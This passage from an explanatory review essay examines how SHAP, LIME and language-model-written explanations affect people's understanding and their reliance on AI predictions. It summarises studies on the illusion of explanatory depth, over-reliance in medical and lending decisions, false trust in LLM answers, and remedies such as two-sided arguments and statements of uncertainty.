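EMCEE improved both the choices and the ratings, so perceived and tested understanding can rise together. LLaVA-1.5 also left people feeling better informed, but it produced about 60% of EMCEE's gain in the ratings and less than 40% of its gain in correct choices, possibly because it made more factual errors. In a sample of 60 answers, raters judged 70% to 77% of LLaVA-1.5's correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 80% to 87% of EMCEE's.

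The ratings were also a poor guide to which explainer people understood best. Before any conversation, those who saw Grad-CAM chose correctly 79% of the time and rated their understanding at 4.00 on average. Those who saw LIME chose correctly only 36% of the time, hardly better than guessing, but rated their understanding higher, at 4.27.

The 358 questions participants asked the agents suggest why a fixed text may not be enough. Of these, 168 were about the explanation the participant was seeing, such as what its colours meant. Another 87 were about basic ideas that a text for experts would not cover, such as what a deep learning model is. The remaining 103 went further, for example by asking about SHAP's limitations.

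The choice task had only five people for each combination of explainer and activity, so the separate results are imprecise. More importantly, the researchers selected images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable-looking explanations, so participants could succeed by learning to prefer explanations that looked reasonable. That habit could mislead people elsewhere because, as Zhang and colleagues note, explanations do not always reflect how a classifier works.

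### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand complex things in more detail than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002. They found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices and natural phenomena lower after trying to explain them.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises several causes. One is that people who can name the parts of a system often assume they know how the parts work together. Another is that an explanation, unlike a simple fact such as the name of a capital city, has no obvious point at which it is complete, so people can't easily tell how much they are missing. Written explanations could encourage both mistakes. A loan narrative names the main features and joins them into a finished account, but doesn't show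 how they interact in the model.

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people reading SHAP values. Participants acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of the risk for each. Colours showed how each feature had affected the estimate. Forty people took part under supervision by video call and 107 took part online without it. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points:

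| When they gave the rating | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the estimates without SHAP values | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After predicting the model's output | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing how well they had done | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group rated their understanding higher after seeing the SHAP values, but the prediction test showed that people had understood little. The online group answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any SHAP values.

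One participant, for example, concluded from a few cases that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another feature also played a part. The explainer had computed each SHAP value correctly, but the general rule the participant drew from them was wrong.

The final drop in the ratings may not be entirely due to the illusion. A poor result on a hard test can make people raise their standard for "understanding", even if they had judged themselves fairly by their earlier one. The study also had no prediction test before people saw the SHAP values, so it doesn't show whether the values improved their predictions.

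Writing an explanation made people more cautious only if they took it seriously. After writing, 48% of the supervised participants lowered their rating, compared with 25% of those online, who had spent much less time on the task.

Lay readers may be especially prone to the illusion. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describes a study in which AI novices were more likely than experts to have "illusory satisfaction". Truss and colleagues' finding that people with little experience of XAI tools gained the most should therefore be treated with caution, since the illusion would produce the same result. Letting people explore a model does not reliably prevent the illusion. It occurred in Chromik and colleagues' study even though participants could enter invented applicants and see the estimates. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding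 in XAI* (2025) also warns that interactive explanations do not guarantee understanding.

### Which measures suit which readers?

Experts such as credit analysts see many cases and have to recognise when a model is likely to behave unexpectedly. The best test for them is to predict the model's output on new cases and on altered versions of familiar ones, with a comparison group that gets no explanation. For developers, choosing between models is also a realistic test, provided that some of the worse models have sensible-looking explanations. Experts who will have a tool like TalkToModel at work should also have it during the test, but they should have to decide for themselves what to ask.

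A rejected applicant sees one decision and has no need to predict what the model would do with other people's applications. Comprehension questions about their own case are more suitable. Suppose the lender's letter names loan length and the low balance as the main reasons, adds that the repayments counted slightly against the applicant, and mentions that the credit history counted in their favour. The test could include these questions, each with "the letter doesn't say" as a possible answer:

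| Question | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Did your credit history help or hurt your application? | It helped | The reader has the direction wrong |
| Which counted more, the repayments or the loan length? | The loan length | The reader has missed which reasons were the main ones |
| Would the lender have approved a shorter loan? | The letter doesn't say | The reader takes a reason for the refusal as advice |
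| Do long loans cause people to default? | The letter doesn't say | The reader takes the model's pattern as a fact about borrowers |

The last two questions matter most because readers can get them wrong even when they find the letter clear. A lender could use a readability formula to catch difficult sentences before the test, and ratings to check whether the letter confuses or annoys people. If the lender also wants people to rate their own understanding, it should first ask them to explain the decision in their own words.

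## Do the explanations help people catch wrong predictions?

A loan officer who understands an explanation still has to decide whether to follow the model. A good explanation can make the officer more willing to accept a prediction, even when it is wrong. Researchers measure how often this happens by recording what people decide when the model is right and when it is wrong.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

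Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and defined the usual terms. Over-reliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is telling right outputs from wrong ones and acting accordingly. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so the gains in trust that Truss and colleagues measured do not show whether people relied on the correct predictions.

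Average accuracy can rise while over-reliance gets worse. Suppose loan officers review 100 applications with a model whose recommendation is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. The officers either accept the recommendation or do the opposite:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
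| Correct decisions (of 100) | 66 | 77 |

With explanations, the officers make 11 more correct decisions but accept five more of the model's errors. They would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every recommendation, which is more than they made with explanations.

The change in accuracy depends on how often the model is right:

$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = p\,\Delta a_{\text{right}} - (1-p)\,\Delta a_{\text{wrong}}$$

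Here *p* is the model's accuracy, and the two Δ*a* terms are the changes in how often people accept right and wrong recommendations. In the example, this gives 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.11. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by the same amount, people's decisions become more accurate whenever the model is right more than half the time, even though people are no better at spotting errors.

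In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found that short written explanations improved people's decisions slightly but did not help them recognise wrong advice. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. The explanations raised the share of right advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The best of the four groups was right 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% it would have achieved by always following the advice.

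### Clinicians reading chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared written and visual explanations in a trial with 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions. An AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant saw the suggestion alone, with a heat map of the regions that mattered most, with a short written explanation, or with both. The participant then said whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

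The suggestions were right 70% of the time. They all came from the same classifier, although participants believed each condition used a different one. The program that wrote the texts had learned from sentences in radiologists' reports, and its input included the predicted finding. Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, but not how faithful it was to the classifier.

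Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only the text were less accurate than those who saw only the heat map (by 6.2 percentage points) or both (by 7.3 points). Participants were misled most when a wrong suggestion came with a text that the radiologists had rated relatively highly. They accepted such suggestions 10.1 points more often than they did without an explanation.

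Text also made people more tolerant of poor explanations. When the suggestion was right but the explanation contained many errors, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heat map, because they were less likely to reject the suggestion when the flawed explanation was text. This tolerance helped them here, but it also led them to accept wrong suggestions.

On average, the participants liked the text best and the heat map least. They also judged the system with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text. A hospital that chose an explanation by asking its staff would probably have picked the text, which caused the most over-reliance.

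### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, in their own words, from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: a brief answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

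| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 5.0 | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column cover wrong diagnoses, whether their explanations were factually correct or incorrect. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. It also beat the brief answer by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

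Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the brief answer. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning than when it gave the brief answer, and radiologists accepted its right diagnoses at least as often.

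The step-by-step format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. However, the advantage was not significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That left fewer cases, so they could have missed a real effect. The step-by-step format was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, which is very little evidence about how radiologists respond to errors.

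The two trials conflict less than they appear to. The 12.2-point gain was measured against no AI at all, whereas Kayser and colleagues compared explained suggestions with the same suggestions unexplained. The closest equivalent is the 7.2-point gain over the brief answer, and part of that may come from better advice. The readers differed too. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and the written case descriptions gave them facts to compare with GPT-4's reasoning. None of GPT-4's wrong step-by-step diagnoses came with a factually correct explanation, so the radiologists who saw this format never faced the combination that most misled Kayser and colleagues' participants.

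### The same explanations for lay people and physicians

In Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (journal version 2026), 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. A classifier gave a prediction that was right for 10 of each person's 12 images. Some people saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a text in which the language model GPT-4V justified the prediction. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with their judgments without AI:

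| What people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text explanations gave the best average result but did the most damage when the classifier was wrong. The average depends on the classifier's accuracy, which was 83%. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate classifier, text would do no better than the prediction alone at about 58% accuracy. This calculation treats all errors as equal, although missing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

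Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. But the physicians had identified only 11.5% of the diseases without AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise protects people from wrong predictions. The students were somewhat more likely than the physicians to be right only when the classifier was right.

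Text was also the least helpful format for the physicians. It raised their accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with about 26 for the prediction alone, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Other medical studies found that explanations can mislead trained readers. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), radiologists assessed lung nodules more accurately with explanations when the model was right, but the explanations could also convince them of a wrong prediction. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

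### False trust in a language model's answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't check the answer themselves. The participants had finished high school, and the questions came from a difficult Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers by the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

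Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text that DeepSeek R1 had generated before answering, and the third saw a summary of it. The fourth saw an explanation of why the answer was right, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. Another language model wrote the explanations for the last two groups after the answer was known.

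| What people saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Reasons for | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasons for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

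$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increase false trust, but by their own formula, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. The measure falls when people accept more right answers, even if they also accept more wrong ones. People who saw only reasons for the answer accepted more of both, and their false trust score fell.

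The share of wrong answers accepted is a better measure of over-reliance. It rose from 54.2% to 58.0% with one-sided reasons, barely changed with reasoning traces, and fell to 46.9% with reasons on both sides. Palod and colleagues say only the two-sided reasons led people to both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but according to the table, the summary did this too, to a smaller extent.

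The benefit of two-sided reasons is plausible but uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to roughly seven answers and could easily be due to chance. When people said they knew the solution immediately, they did worse with two-sided reasons, judging correctly 61.5% of the time, compared with 80.0% after seeing the answer alone. Few judgments fell into this category, but arguments against a right answer might well make someone who already knows it doubt it.

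These explanations are a language model's arguments for its own answer. None of the trials described here tested narratives based on SHAP values, so they are indirect evidence about loan letters. The closest is the skin study, in which a language model justified another model's prediction using the photograph rather than attribution scores.

### Why fluent text persuades

A language model asked to justify a prediction will usually produce reasons for it, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The explanations can sound equally confident in both cases, so readers can't use tone to spot the errors. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation matched the mole's irregular shape, colour and border to the standard warning signs. Such explanations relied on features that were only partly present or hard to see.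 They rarely contained outright falsehoods, so this problem differs from the plausible falsehoods that Van den Bulck and colleagues found.

Text also leaves less work for the reader. Someone looking at a heat map has to work out what the highlighted region means, and someone given similar images has to compare them, but a text states the conclusion and connects it to the evidence. Xu and colleagues suggest that text can also change what people see, because someone who has just read about an irregular border may interpret an unclear edge as irregular.

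In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) review further reasons. Readers who don't examine an explanation closely may judge it by its fluency or superficial signs of expertise, and some trust a system more just because it offers an explanation. People also tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Developers train language models on such preferences, which makes the models more likely to produce text that people find satisfying.

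Participants' comments in an earlier experiment fit this account. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge difficult factual claims with explanations from ChatGPT. Participants often said that an explanation looked convincing even when its reasoning or quotation was wrong, especially if it quoted a source. Others said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they did not notice a difference.

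In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), Xu explains that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. Vague wording may make this problem worse by giving readers less to check. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), Zewe reports that lay people in the skin study found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

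### Showing evidence against the prediction

Si and colleagues tested two-sided explanations before Palod and colleagues did. People judged 59% of the claims correctly without help and 74% with ChatGPT's explanations, but on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, accuracy fell from 49% to 35%. Showing arguments for and against each claim significantly reduced this over-reliance on ChatGPT. However, people who saw both sides were no more accurate overall than people who read Wikipedia passages. The Wikipedia readers were right 73% of the time and took two and a half times as long as people who read ChatGPT's explanations.

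The two-sided version in that experiment also did not tell people which side ChatGPT had chosen, so some of the improvement may have come from hiding the verdict rather than from the counterarguments. Palod and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the answer visible, but their result is less certain.

A lender could apply the idea in a text for loan officers. In the invented refusal, the SHAP table already shows that the clean credit history counted in the applicant's favour, with a score of −0.07. The model's estimate of 60% already includes that effect, so the score is not evidence that the estimate is wrong. A loan officer would learn more from facts the model lacked, such as the applicant's savings at another bank, but a language model that sees only the SHAP table cannot supply these.

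Pointing out a conflict without explaining it may have little effect. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants separate verdicts based on a car's photographs and on its specifications. These participants accepted the overall advice more often when the two verdicts agreed, but did not change their decisions when the verdicts conflicted. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. It was therefore reasonable to ignore a conflict, but a mistake to trust the advice more when the verdicts agreed.

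### Stating uncertainty

A warning helps only if it is stronger when the model is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the same caution appears on every loan recommendation and makes officers accept 10 percentage points fewer of both the right and the wrong ones. If the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, officers reject two more wrong recommendations but also eight more right ones, so they make six fewer correct decisions.

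The evidence on whether showing uncertainty helps is mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises experiments in which statements of uncertainty reduced over-reliance, and in which highlighting a language model's confidence helped people catch errors. In another experiment it cites, marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer also reduced over-reliance, but people often took longer and appropriate reliance did not reliably improve. According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice, also reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

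Asking people to decide before they see the model's prediction is one way to make them think. Xu and colleagues recommend it because seeing the prediction first seemed to make people defer to it more. Among physicians who read GPT-4V's texts, the share who were right only when the classifier was right was 19 points higher if they saw the prediction first. With about 20 physicians in each combination of format and order, the difference is roughly four people. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group.

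### Adding a picture or a source

The best evidence for pairing text with a visual explanation is Kayser and colleagues' trial, in which adding a heat map to the text reduced over-reliance. The pair worked best when a right suggestion came with a good explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a poor one. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. In the opposite cases it was 3.9 points lower, though this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). A clinician cannot know in advance which kind of case they have, and across all cases the pair was not significantly better than the suggestion alone.

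People may also rate the combination highly and still miss wrong predictions. In Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 33 physicians rated a written report with a box drawn around the relevant area above the other explanations tested, but half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

The benefit may also be smaller for loans. A heat map directs a clinician to part of the X-ray, where they can look for the disease themselves. A SHAP chart beside a loan narrative repeats the scores that the text already describes, so it could reveal a mistake in the text but not in the prediction.

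Like a heat map, links to sources let the reader look at the evidence. Kim and colleagues tested them with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources increased acceptance of right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers did. For a loan officer, the equivalent of a source would be the bank statement behind the 150-euro balance. It would show whether the model had the right figure, but not whether the model had given that figure too much weight.
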